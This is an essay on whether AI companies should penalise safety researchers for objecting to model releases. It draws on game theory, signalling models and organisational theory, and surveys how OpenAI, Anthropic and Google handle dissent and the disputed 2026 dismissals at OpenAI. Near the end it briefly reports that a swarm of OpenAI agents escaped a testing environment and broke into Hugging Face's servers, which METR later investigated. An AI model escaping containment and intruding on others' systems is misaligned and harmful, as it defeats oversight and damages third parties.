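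This is decent evidence that MPs use rebellion to distinguish themselves from their party, but it doesn't show that they are insincere. Slapin and colleagues also looked at welfare votes in Tony Blair's first term. Labour MPs were more likely to rebel if many of their constituents claimed benefits, with a chance of about 25% near the top of the range and 14% near the bottom. Those MPs may have wanted to win votes, to protect their constituents from a cut, or both. *Roll Call Rebels* (Kirkland and Slapin, 2018) extended the argument about strategic dissent to the US House.

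The theory also poses a problem for supporters of suspension. MPs with little hope of promotion have the least to lose, and the researchers suggest that punishment may even help some of them look like independent mavericks. They did not test this directly, but if they are right, suspension would hurt a habitual grandstander little and an ambitious MP who rebels once over something important much more.

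### Objectors and "disagree and commit"

A safety researcher could grandstand like an MP whose party has a comfortable majority. The researcher advises on releases but usually can't block them, so they can oppose every launch with little risk of stopping one. People will forget the objection if the model turns out to be harmless, but if it does damage, the researcher will seem to have been right, and the engineers who built the safeguards will get the blame for whatever they missed.

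Public criticism certainly has an audience. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026). That February, Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people "loud quitting" from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week.

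These are weak examples of free-riding, though. People who resign give up a salary and any influence over the next release, and there is no evidence that Coxon or the others resigned for attention. An objection in a confidential memo might impress a few colleagues or give its writer a reputation for being difficult, but it doesn't reach 100 million people.

The better argument for discipline is that reopening decisions takes time. Amazon's *Leadership Principles* include a rule called "disagree and commit". Leaders must challenge decisions they disagree with, even when that is uncomfortable or exhausting, but once the company has decided they "commit wholly". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, explained the rule in a letter to shareholders, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*. He had told a team that he doubted a series it wanted to make for Amazon Studios, then backed it anyway. The team could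 weigh his opinion without having to spend weeks changing it.

Bezos also said that when nobody settles a deep disagreement, "whoever has more stamina carries the decision." He wanted teams to take such disputes quickly to senior managers, and a safety team would be hard to run any other way.

If one researcher can reopen a launch decision every week without new evidence, the result depends on people's patience rather than on how dangerous the model is, and colleagues lose time they could spend on safeguards.

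But "disagree and commit" hardly supports penalizing people for objecting, since its first half requires them to object. Bezos said that bosses should commit too, sometimes letting the team go ahead despite their own disagreement. He also recommended lighter procedures for decisions that a company can reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that people have already downloaded, and withdrawal doesn't undo any harm. A bad television series mostly costs Amazon money, but a dangerous model could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. It seems reasonable to ask safety staff to stop repeating old arguments after a decision, but not to ask them to ignore new evidence.

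### Who free-rides on safety work

A safety team mainly produces knowledge of a model's dangers. Suppose several testers notice that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen. If one of them tells management and the company fixes the problem, everyone is safer, including the testers who said nothing. The tester who spoke up has to sit through awkward meetings and may annoy the boss. In this case the silent testers are the free-riders, and a penalty for objecting would punish the only person who contributed.

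People do seem to leave it to each other to raise problems. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) proposed in *The voice bystander effect* that employees become less willing to raise a problem when they think their colleagues also know about it. They surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, then ran experiments with 163 students and 440 working adults. According to Maryland Smith's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019), the effect remained after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and thought it would make a difference. Protecting objectors from punishment would therefore not be enough to make all of them speak.

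Product teams can free-ride on safety teams. A product engineer who sees a model behave strangely may carry on preparing the launch, assuming that the testers will catch the problem. Some of this is a sensible division of labour, but it becomes free-riding when the product team wants the protection of a safety review and won't give the testers enough time, access or information to do one. The product team gets the credit for launching on time, while much of the benefit of a careful review goes to others.

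AI companies can also free-ride on each other's caution. If one company delays a risky model, its rivals share the benefit of avoiding a disaster and may also take the cautious company's customers. Fortune (2026), in an earlier article on Coxon's resignation, described the theory that a lab should get there first because no rival will act as responsibly. A company that believes this won't see itself as free-riding, but if several believe it, none of them has much reason to slow down. Suspending safety staff doesn't solve this problem, and could make it worse if a company that hears fewer objections releases models faster and its rivals feel they have to keep up.

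### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced a simple model of this kind of silence. In the model, a group needs one volunteer, everyone benefits if somebody volunteers, and each person would prefer that somebody else do it.

The model can be applied to a safety team in which *n* people see the same danger and one objection is enough to stop the release. If anyone objects, all of them gain *b*, and each person who objects loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody objects, they all get nothing. Each person does better by objecting if they expect the others to stay silent, and by staying silent if they expect someone else to object.

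The team does well if everyone knows whose job it is to object. There are *n* such equilibria, one for each possible volunteer, but Diekmann (1993) notes that people usually can't reach one without coordinating. If the testers are all alike and decide separately, the remaining possibility is that each stays silent with the same probability, *q*.

In equilibrium, objecting and staying silent must be equally attractive. Objecting gives a tester *b* − *c* for certain. Staying silent gives *b* unless the other *n* − 1 testers are silent too, so on average it is worth *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)). The two are equal when *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, which means that:

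- each person stays silent with probability *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1));
- nobody objects with probability *q*^*n* = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

If each of five testers gains 100 when the company stops the release and loses 10 by objecting, each objects with a probability of about 44%, and the chance that nobody objects is about 5.6%. If the company starts suspending objectors, raising the loss to 40, each tester objects only about 20% of the time, and the chance that nobody objects rises to about 32%.

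| Testers who see the danger | Nobody objects, cost of 10 | Nobody objects, cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 16% |
| 5 | 5.6% | 32% |
| 20 | 8.9% | 38% |

Adding testers doesn't help in this model, because each one then relies more on the others. The penalty also hurts people who never receive it, because everyone's average payoff in equilibrium is *b* − *c*, which falls from 90 to 60. If the cost rises above 100, for instance because an objector would lose a job and valuable shares, nobody objects.

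These numbers are only an illustration, and several of the assumptions are doubtful. One objection often won't stop a launch. If managers act only when several testers object, more people have to take the risk, but a company may also find it harder to suspend a group, as Labour found with its welfare rebels. The model also treats every objection as correct, so it leaves out the main benefit that supporters of the penalty would claim, which is fewer needless objections.

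Testers also differ in how much they care about stopping a bad release. Many people presumably choose safety work because they want to protect the public. If all five testers valued stopping the release at 1,000 rather than 100, the chance that all of them stay silent would be under 2% even with the penalty. But caring about strangers may not be enough. In an experiment by Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), described in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, one player proposed how to divide a pot of money, and only some of the others knew its size. These insiders could reveal it to the rest. According to an earlier version of the paper, insiders often left this to each other when their only motive was to help others, but not when they stood to gain money themselves. Safety staff who object on the public's behalf look more like the insiders who only wanted to help others.

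Experiments only partly support the model's predictions. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that larger groups were less likely to have no volunteer. *Yes, I'll do it* (2019) tested groups of three to about 100 people and found that a higher cost reduced volunteering only in the smallest groups. *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), a field experiment with more than 2,000 online workers, found no effect of team size, although the workers did respond to incentives to free-ride.

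So a large safety team may be less prone to silence than the table suggests, and a penalty may do less damage there. The prediction is more worrying when only two or three people understand a danger. But none of these experiments threatened anyone's career, so they don't measure how much a real suspension would deter staff from objecting.

Colleagues can also talk to each other, and a company can make one person responsible for objecting. With a benefit of 100 and a loss of 40, that person should still speak up, because a net gain of 60 is better than nothing. This would remove the excuse that somebody else will do it, but a hostile manager would also know whom to remove.

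### Penalising people who bypass review

A penalty for bypassing safety review changes the product manager's incentives, but anyone who objects still loses 10. Suppose a manager would gain 30 by releasing a model before the tests are finished, and would lose 40 if anyone reported it. Five colleagues know about the plan, and they face the same choice as the five testers. The chance that at least one reports it is about 94%, so the manager can expect to lose about 38 and does better to wait.

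If the company also punishes people who speak up, and a colleague's loss from reporting rises to 40, that chance falls to about 68%. The manager's expected loss drops to about 27, which is less than the gain, so bypassing the tests becomes worthwhile. A company that adopted both penalties might therefore find that punishing people who speak up undermined the penalty for bypassing tests. The exact figures are arbitrary, and a company could catch some breaches from its own records. But where it relies on colleagues to report, it has to keep their loss from reporting small.

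A manager who fears suspension may wait for tests that add very little, or care more about completing the checklist than about what the tests found. In the same letter, Bezos warned about junior leaders who defend a bad outcome by saying they followed the process. The penalty gives testers time to finish their work, but it doesn't make them more willing to object. Someone still has to tell management that the results are bad, and each tester can hope that a colleague will do it.

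## What a penalty does to the number and quality of objections

A company that suspends safety staff for objecting will almost certainly receive fewer objections. This could be an improvement if the lost objections are mostly mistaken or insincere, because managers might then take the rest more seriously. But people with good evidence also face suspension. Unless the penalty mostly deters people without good evidence, the remaining objections become only a little more credible, and the company misses dangerous models much more often.

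### Why managers might believe a costly objection

If staff can object without penalty, the chief executive can't tell sincere memos from opportunistic ones and may start ignoring all of them. If staff could lose their roles for objecting, those with only a vague worry or a grudge might not bother, and the chief executive could infer that anyone who still objected had a strong reason.

Economists call this costly signalling. Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists it first among five reasons to believe someone who is openly trying to change your mind. It works when people find a message easier to send if their information supports it.

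A model of American courts gives the argument some support. A higher court can't review every decision, so it relies partly on others, such as dissenting judges, to point out when a lower court has defied it. *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* (Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec, 2014) assumes that sending this signal has a downside for the sender, and finds that whistleblowing is most informative when rare. A judge who dissented from every ruling wouldn't help the higher court decide which ones to review.

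Suspension is a flawed signal of an objection's quality because a researcher loses the same salary and access whether the objection is right or wrong. People differ in how badly they want to stop the release, so the penalty mainly selects for determination. Someone who has seen alarming test results is probably determined, but so is someone who opposes every launch on principle. Someone with a job offer from a competitor has little to lose by objecting.

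Lohmann (1993), in *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action*, found the same problem with protests. A political leader can learn from the size of a protest because people give something up to take part. But some extremists protest regardless of what they know, to manipulate the leader, while other people stay home with information the leader could have used.

Employees may also disobey an instruction so that others think they have very accurate information. This can happen in the model in *Yes-Men and No-Men* (Kim and Ryu, 2003), where only the employee knows how accurate their own information is. A penalty might make this kind of defiance more impressive, much as suspension may help some rebel MPs look independent.

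A company could try to fix this by reinstating anyone who turned out to be right. Further tests would sometimes show who was right. But if the objection stops the release, nobody may ever learn whether the model would have caused harm, and if the release goes ahead and causes harm, reinstatement comes too late to prevent it.

### A worked example

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a company plans 100 releases, 20 of them hazardous and 80 safe. Staff make good-faith objections to 80% of the hazardous releases and 10% of the safe ones. Opportunistic objections arise independently in 15% of all releases.

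A hazardous release draws no objection only if both kinds of objection are absent, which has a probability of 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17. So 83% of hazardous releases draw at least one objection, or 16.6 of the 20. For a safe release, the probability of no objection is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, so 23.5% draw at least one, or 18.8 of the 80. Staff therefore object to 35.4 releases in all, and a release with an objection has a 47% chance of being hazardous (16.6 ÷ 35.4).

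Suppose that suspending objectors halves good-faith objections, to 40% of hazardous releases and 5% of safe ones, and cuts opportunistic objections by two thirds, to 5% of all releases. The chance that nobody objects to a hazardous release rises to 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so only 43% of the 20 hazardous releases, or 8.6, draw an objection. For a safe release the chance rises to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so 7.8 of the 80 safe releases draw one. The chance that a release that draws an objection is hazardous is now 8.6 ÷ 16.4, or 52%.

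| | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous releases that draw an objection | 16.6 of 20 | 8.6 of 20 |
| Safe releases that draw an objection | 18.8 of 80 | 7.8 of 80 |
| Chance of hazard if anyone objects | 47% | 52% |
| Chance of hazard if nobody objects | 5% | 14% |

The penalty makes objections more believable, but only by about five percentage points, even though it is harder on opportunists than on sincere objectors. Its effect on unopposed releases is arguably more important, since about one in seven of them is hazardous with the penalty, compared with about one in 19 without it.

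If every objection stops a release, the penalty prevents 11 false alarms (18.8 − 7.8) but causes the company to miss 8 more hazards (16.6 − 8.6). It therefore reduces total harm only if a missed hazard does less than about 1.4 times (11 ÷ 8) as much harm as a false alarm.

If a needless delay costs the company $100 million, the penalty is worthwhile only when releasing a hazardous model costs less than about $140 million. The severe harms in OpenAI's framework would cost vastly more than that. Many hazards would be far milder, such as a model that gives bad medical advice until the company withdraws it, but even these could easily cost more than 1.4 times as much as a needless delay.

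The signalling argument could make a difference because managers don't have to stop a release whenever someone objects. Suppose a chief executive stops a release only when the model is more likely than not to be hazardous. Without the penalty, a model that draws an objection has a 47% chance of being hazardous, so she ignores every objection and all 20 hazardous models are released. With the penalty, the chance is 52%, so she acts on every objection and stops 8.6 of the 20.

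But her rule makes sense only if she considers a missed hazard no worse than a false alarm. A manager who thinks a missed hazard is ten times worse should stop any release with more than a one in eleven chance (about 9%) of being hazardous. She would act on objections with or without the penalty. Without it, she could also safely approve the releases that nobody opposed, since their chance of hazard is 5%. With the penalty, that chance is 14%, so she should hesitate to release anything without further testing that doesn't rely on testers speaking up.

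The penalty helps a manager who weighs the harms correctly only if a missed hazard is between about 0.9 and 1.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. Below 0.9, even the more believable objections aren't worth acting on, and above 1.4, the harm from missed hazards outweighs the benefit of avoiding delays.

### Changing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on whom the penalty deters and how common hazards are. Each case in the table below changes only one part of the example. If every objection stops a release, the penalty does more harm than good when a missed hazard is worse than a false alarm by more than the factor in the last column.

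| What changes | Chance of hazard given an objection | Hazardous releases that draw one | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47% → 52% | 83% → 43% | 1.4 |
| Only 5 of the 100 releases are hazardous | 16% → 19% | 83% → 43% | 6.5 |
| Opportunists object to half of all releases before the penalty | 29% → 52% | 90% → 43% | 3.9 |
| The penalty deters only opportunists | 47% → 58% | 83% → 81% | 18 |
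| The penalty deters opportunists and mostly mistaken good-faith objectors | 47% → 73% | 83% → 73% | 6.9 |
| The penalty doesn't deter opportunists | 47% → 39% | 83% → 49% | 0.5 |

The penalty works best when it deters only opportunists, because it then prevents 7.2 false alarms and lets through only 0.4 more hazards. Those extra hazards get through because opportunists sometimes object to a model that happens to be dangerous, and the penalty deters those objections too. Supporters presumably have something like this in mind, but a manager would have to recognise opportunists reliably and convince everyone else that they would not be penalised for objecting.

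The penalty also does fairly well if sincere people with weak evidence give up and those with strong evidence persist. In that case, good-faith objections fall from 80% to 72% of hazardous releases and from 10% to 2% of safe ones. That could happen if testers who had found something terrible felt they had to speak. However, dangers often first appear as ambiguous results. A tester with one odd finding may need colleagues to help investigate it, and the penalty gives them good reason to keep quiet until the evidence is overwhelming.

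The case for the penalty is also stronger when hazards are rarer, because objectors can interrupt more safe releases. If only one release in 100 is hazardous, the break-even point rises to 34 times the cost of a delay. At $100 million per delay, the penalty would still be a mistake if the hazardous model did more than $3.4 billion of damage.

If the penalty deters sincere objectors but not opportunists, the chance that there is a hazard when someone objects falls from 47% to 39%. Opportunists might be undeterred if they wanted publicity or already had another job lined up. In this case, the penalty is worthwhile only if a missed hazard does less than half as much harm as a false alarm.

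These calculations assume an objection either happens or doesn't. They also count each false alarm as a pure loss, although a delayed launch may give engineers time to fix smaller problems. And they take the staff's response to the penalty as given, although it would depend partly on what their managers wanted to hear.

### What staff tell a boss who wants to launch

Most employees who fear a penalty would probably still object, but they might send a milder memo. An influential economic model in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) helps explain why. It shows that employees have an incentive to agree with a supervisor whenever their pay depends on the supervisor's judgement of their work.

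Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model, in which a boss needs to estimate some number and has a rough guess. An employee can get a better estimate by working hard, but the boss can't observe the effort, and nobody will learn the true answer. The boss can therefore reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own guess. This encourages the employee to work hard, since careful estimates of the same thing tend to agree, but also to find out what the boss thinks.

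Suppose a manager believes a safeguard has a 5% chance of failing, and a tester's experiments suggest 25%. If the tester's bonus depends on agreeing with the manager, the tester earns more by reporting 15% than 25%. The manager then sees a result close to her own estimate and becomes more confident, when the 25% figure should have worried her.

Conformity in the model is a side effect of trying to make people work, even though nobody enjoys flattery. Prendergast found that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its employees honest. Conformity also tends to make decision-making more centralised.

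A penalty for objecting would create an incentive similar to a bonus for agreeing with the boss, but without the benefit. The bonus at least gives a tester a reason to do careful experiments, whereas a tester who fears suspension for bad news may prefer not to run the experiment. The penalty also applies only to objections, not to wrongly reporting that a model is safe, so the reports would lean towards release.

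Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) replied in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get employees both to work hard and to tell the truth, which is a good reason not to apply the model too literally. Such a contract is hard to write for a risk that may never materialise, but their result means that motivating people doesn't inevitably lead to dishonest reporting.

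A post on Overcoming Bias argues that if Prendergast's bosses wanted accurate estimates, they should hide their own opinions until the employee had finished, but that real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that this is partly because they have bosses too. A manager whose staff all disagree with her may look incompetent to her superiors, so she tells her staff what she thinks and quietly discourages dissent. An announced launch date has much the same effect, because everyone on the safety team knows which result management is hoping for.

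Some workplaces have the opposite problem. A reader who commented on the post had mostly worked in places where disagreeing with management was fashionable, because "a geek always wants to look smarter than a suit". An AI company might well be such a place, which might give its managers some reason to discount objections.

McEntire (2024), in *Dysmemic Pressure*, an essay that combines Prendergast's model with other theories but does not test them, argues that the pressure to shade a report is worst when the person who receives it also evaluates its author. An engineer whose manager controls her performance review has more reason to shade a report than one who works for an independent quality department. The essay also draws on Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model of communication, in which messages become vaguer as the interests of the two sides diverge, until they carry no information.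 McEntire's example is the status report that always reads "on track". A safety report that calls every risk "manageable" would be a similar failure, and managers would struggle to detect it by counting objections.

### Why a decision maker may need people who disagree

The theories so far treat disagreement as a source of information. Disagreement can also affect how carefully a leader decides. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models an organisation in which a decision maker chooses a project and an implementer carries it out. The decision maker has better information. Each of them has a favourite project, and dissent means that their favourites differ.

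If the decision maker and the implementer prefer the same project, the decision maker can choose it despite discouraging evidence, and the implementer will still work hard. An implementer who prefers a different project may do a half-hearted job if they suspect that the decision maker is merely indulging a preference. This gives the decision maker more reason to follow the evidence, which also makes the choice more credible. But people put less effort into projects they dislike, so an organisation can have too much dissent as well as too little.

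In an AI company, the decision maker might be a chief executive who is eager to launch, and the implementers might be the engineers who build the safeguards. She can approve the launch on weak evidence if all the engineers share her enthusiasm, but if several have doubts, she needs convincing test results to get their best work. Replacing the doubters with enthusiasts would make the launch run more smoothly, but it would also remove one of her reasons to wait for the results.

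The model fits testers less well than engineers, because testers advise on the release rather than carry it out. It also depends on what people want, whether or not they say it. Engineers who keep their doubts to themselves may still work half-heartedly, and a chief executive who expects this still has a reason to choose carefully. A penalty that silenced engineers but didn't drive them out would therefore leave this benefit of dissent partly intact, along with the loss of motivation, while one that drove them out would remove both.

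But managers do need some power to discipline people. In a model by Ting, a political scientist, an employee's effort determines the quality of a project, and a manager decides whether to approve the project and whether to discipline the employee. The employee can also go over the manager's head to a politician, who may overrule the decision. Protecting employees who do this brings out information but can make it harder for the manager to motivate them. For example, a tester who had done careless work might hope that objecting to the launch would protect her from discipline. This is a reason to let managers penalise careless work, but it doesn't justify penalising the objection.

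### Threats against people who report

The absence of an objection may carry little information because someone has threatened the person who would have objected. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this with three players: a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who can report the agent. Nobody can verify the report, and the agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

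If the principal intervenes after every report and at no other time, any intervention reveals that the monitor has reported. The agent can then threaten to punish the monitor only after an intervention, a threat that is very effective and burdens the agent little. A principal who responds too readily to reports may therefore stop receiving them.

The solution is to make interventions a less reliable sign that someone has spoken. For example, a company's board could order an independent retest whenever a tester secretly reports a problem, and also retest 20% of the other launches at random. If testers report problems with 5 launches in 100, the board orders 24 retests, 5 because of reports and 19 by chance. A product manager who blames a tester for a retest then has only about a 21% chance of being right. If he punishes testers anyway, most of them will have kept quiet, so keeping quiet no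 longer protects a tester from punishment. The drawback is that the company has to run 19 retests nobody asked for, although a few of them might find something.

Random retests work much better against a bullying product manager than against a policy of suspending objectors. In the model, the principal wants the truth and somebody else retaliates. If the chief executive both receives the objections and suspends the objectors, random retests ordered by the chief executive offer little protection. A board or an outside regulator would have to act as the principal, and the tester would need a confidential way to reach them. The method also can't conceal the identity of someone who has already signed a critical memo to the release committee.

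Penalties can distort reports even when the company punishes the right people. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled a boss who may abuse several subordinates, each of whom can report it. When the punishment is large relative to the boss's benefit from the abuse, the boss avoids abusing several people at once. A victim therefore has reason to think the others have nothing to report, but also wants them to report, because a lone accusation is risky. In the model, these two effects can make the reports almost uninformative and abuse very likely, and one remedy is to reduce the punishment.

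This is a useful warning about the penalty for bypassing safety review. If skipping a test would ruin a manager's career, the company might demand several witnesses before acting, and a single tester might not dare to come forward. But the comparison is loose, because victims of abuse each know about a different act, whereas testers often see the same results, and the company's own records may show whether a test was skipped.

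### Who leaves, who stays and who applies

Over several years, a penalty could change the safety team more than it changes any individual's behaviour. The economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong, but usually not what.

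Hirschman's theory grew out of a puzzle about Nigeria's railways, which performed badly even though lorries competed with them. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* explains, the businesses most likely to complain had switched to lorries. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so their managers didn't much mind the lost revenue. Hirschman thought something similar could happen to a public school if the parents who cared most about education moved their children to private schools. Losing their complaints would probably harm the school more than their departure would help it.

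Safety staff could leave in the same order. A penalty for objecting gives people who would have objected more reason to resign instead, and those with the best offers elsewhere can do so most easily. If an AI company has plenty of money and applicants, its managers, like those of the subsidised railway, may not feel the loss for some time.

However, the possibility of exit can also strengthen voice. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* assumes that both have drawbacks. An organisation's leaders can prevent exit by changing policy, and members who use voice despite its drawbacks get a share of what everyone gains by avoiding exit. A researcher whom the company badly needs can therefore bargain over a release by threatening to leave, but a junior tester whom it could replace in a month cannot. Hirschman's theory also concerns people who choose to leave, whereas a company chooses whom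 to suspend. If it suspended only obstructive people, the remaining team might be better at its job.

Another illustrative calculation suggests how quickly the penalty could change the team. Suppose that 10 members of a 20-person safety team are candid, meaning that they will object if they see a danger, and that four people leave and are replaced each year. Under the penalty, three of the four leavers are candid, because the company removes them or they resign. Only one of the four replacements is candid, because candid people become less willing to apply. The team has a net loss of two candid members a year, leaving four after three years.

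If the company drops the penalty, the four people who leave each year are typical of the whole team, and half of the new recruits are candid. The number of candid members rises to about 5 after one year and 7 after three, but takes five years to return to 8. It recovers more slowly than it fell because ending the penalty doesn't bring back the people it drove out. The estimate may be optimistic, since it assumes that applicants immediately forget about the suspensions.

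The remaining staff may also lose the habit of looking for problems. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) models a group whose members first decide whether to keep up their ability to judge established practice, and later whether to act on that judgement when something new happens. Members keep up this ability by asking awkward questions while everything still seems to be working. Their colleagues can see the questions but not the motives, so they have to guess whether a questioner is being diligent or difficult.

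Colleagues' guess about whether a question is diligent depends on how common diligent questions are. Suppose a safety team hears 20 diligent questions a month and 5 from people who just want attention. Colleagues who assume that any given question is diligent will be right 80% of the time. If a penalty cut the diligent questions to 5 and the attention-seekers carried on as before, they would be right only half the time. Asking questions would then look more suspicious, so even fewer diligent people would ask them. The same group can settle into a culture where most people ask questions or one where hardly anybody does.

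Galindo-Silva finds that protecting dissent immediately affects people who already have something to say. Rebuilding the ability to judge takes longer because it depends on turnover and on people having occasion to change their habits. Protection can do harm at first if the people it encourages to act are too often wrong. The model is theoretical and covers political communities as well as organisations, so it can't predict how long a real safety team would take to recover. But if it is roughly right, a company that ended its suspensions and still heard no objections would be wrong to conclude that its staff had no concerns, since some might have stopped looking for problems years earlier.

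## How AI companies handle objections, and the disputed removals of safety staff

No major AI company appears to have published a rule that punishes staff for opposing a release. But several safety staff have lost their jobs or roles in what looked to them or to outsiders like punishment for speaking up. The companies usually give another reason. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026, the two sides seem to disagree more about whether the researchers had permission for what they did than about what they did.

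### Following an objection through a release

Suppose a tester finds, a week before a launch, that a safeguard against helping people make pathogens fails one time in ten. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the finding has to get into the evidence that the Safety Advisory Group reviews. The tester is unlikely to sit on the group, so much depends on how colleagues write up the finding. Even if the group asks for a stronger safeguard, the chief executive can refuse unless the board steps in. The tester can find out from the group's summary whether the finding made a difference, but the framework offers no appeal if it did not.

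Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the tester could write a comment on the draft risk report. The board receives these comments, so directors can read the objection itself rather than a manager's summary. This is an advantage, but the comments normally reach the board along with a decision management has already made. They are probably more useful for holding executives to account afterwards than for stopping an imminent launch.

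Google has published less about how an individual employee's objection would reach decision-makers. Besides its Launch Review forum, the company had internal councils, including an AGI Safety Council, that could review its plans when a model came close to a dangerous capability, according to the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A tester would presumably have to persuade a manager to take a finding to one of these bodies.

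OpenAI and Google, like Anthropic, have channels for complaints. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, lets staff go to a manager, the legal or personnel department, or an anonymous hotline, and forbids retaliation against people who report in good faith. In 2024, Google told employees in its code of conduct to speak up about anything that didn't seem right, and prohibited retaliation against those who reported violations.

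Before OpenAI published its policy, journalists revealed in May 2024 that its exit agreements had threatened departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms. In June, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for companies to promise not to punish people who went public after the other routes had failed.

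The companies have met some of these requests, but all three still protect staff who report wrongdoing better than staff who disagree about risk. Their promises also don't make clear how freely a researcher may talk to an outside evaluator the company has brought in, and this became the main issue in the dispute at OpenAI.

### Reorganisations of OpenAI's safety teams

Staff who object also need someone to hear them, and OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. In May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team, which it had announced less than a year earlier to work on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people. Both of the team's leaders had just left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October OpenAI closed a team that advised on whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI.

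In early 2026 OpenAI broke up a third team, which promoted the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the seven employees moved to other teams and that their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist".

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026 is partly about what counts as disbanding. If a company dissolved a team but kept all its people and their work, each side would be partly right.

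Whether safety testers have their own team or are spread across others still affects how they raise concerns. A dedicated team has a head whose job includes taking bad news to the chief executive, and its members can compare results before any of them has to object. Testers on other teams may report to managers who have their own launches to worry about, but they may also see problems earlier because they work beside the people who build the models. OpenAI's defenders could reasonably say that safety work belongs everywhere in the company, but the company would then need to make clear who takes objections to senior management.

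A company can also remove someone from a safety role by reorganising, without accusing them of anything. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, led OpenAI's Preparedness team until July 2024, when the company moved him to a job focused on AI reasoning. OpenAI said he would continue to work on safety, and Altman said he had started a new and very important research project. Two senior colleagues took over his responsibilities. Mądry did not publicly describe the move as a punishment, and there is no public evidence that he had opposed a release. The move may in effect have been a promotion, but an outsider would have seen much the same thing if OpenAI had wanted a more accommodating head of Preparedness, since companies rarely give that as the reason.

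### The dismissals at OpenAI in autumn 2026

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to agree to limits on models whose reasoning humans can't monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and safety researchers can search it for signs of bad behaviour. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, jointly led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

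On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed all three. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

The timing of the dismissals made people suspicious. On 12 September Altman had publicly endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, dates the dismissals to two days after the signing and argues that OpenAI had promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. Koch and his two co-authors help AI whistleblowers speak out, so they are hardly neutral, but the timing still looks bad for OpenAI.

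On 8 October the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to three bodies that oversee safety at the company: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. OpenAI replied the next day that it had dismissed them "after a thorough investigation" that found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported.

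OpenAI has not published the specific violations. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three, including breaches of its information policies, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them are more specific. Korbak said the head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said the reason she was given was that she had accessed an executive's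 email.

Korbak and his colleagues don't deny that he shared information with METR. They say this was his job, that the investigation was unprecedented, and that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went along. By their account, Balesni was working with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. They say Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department didn't. According to them, the executive's messages appeared among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

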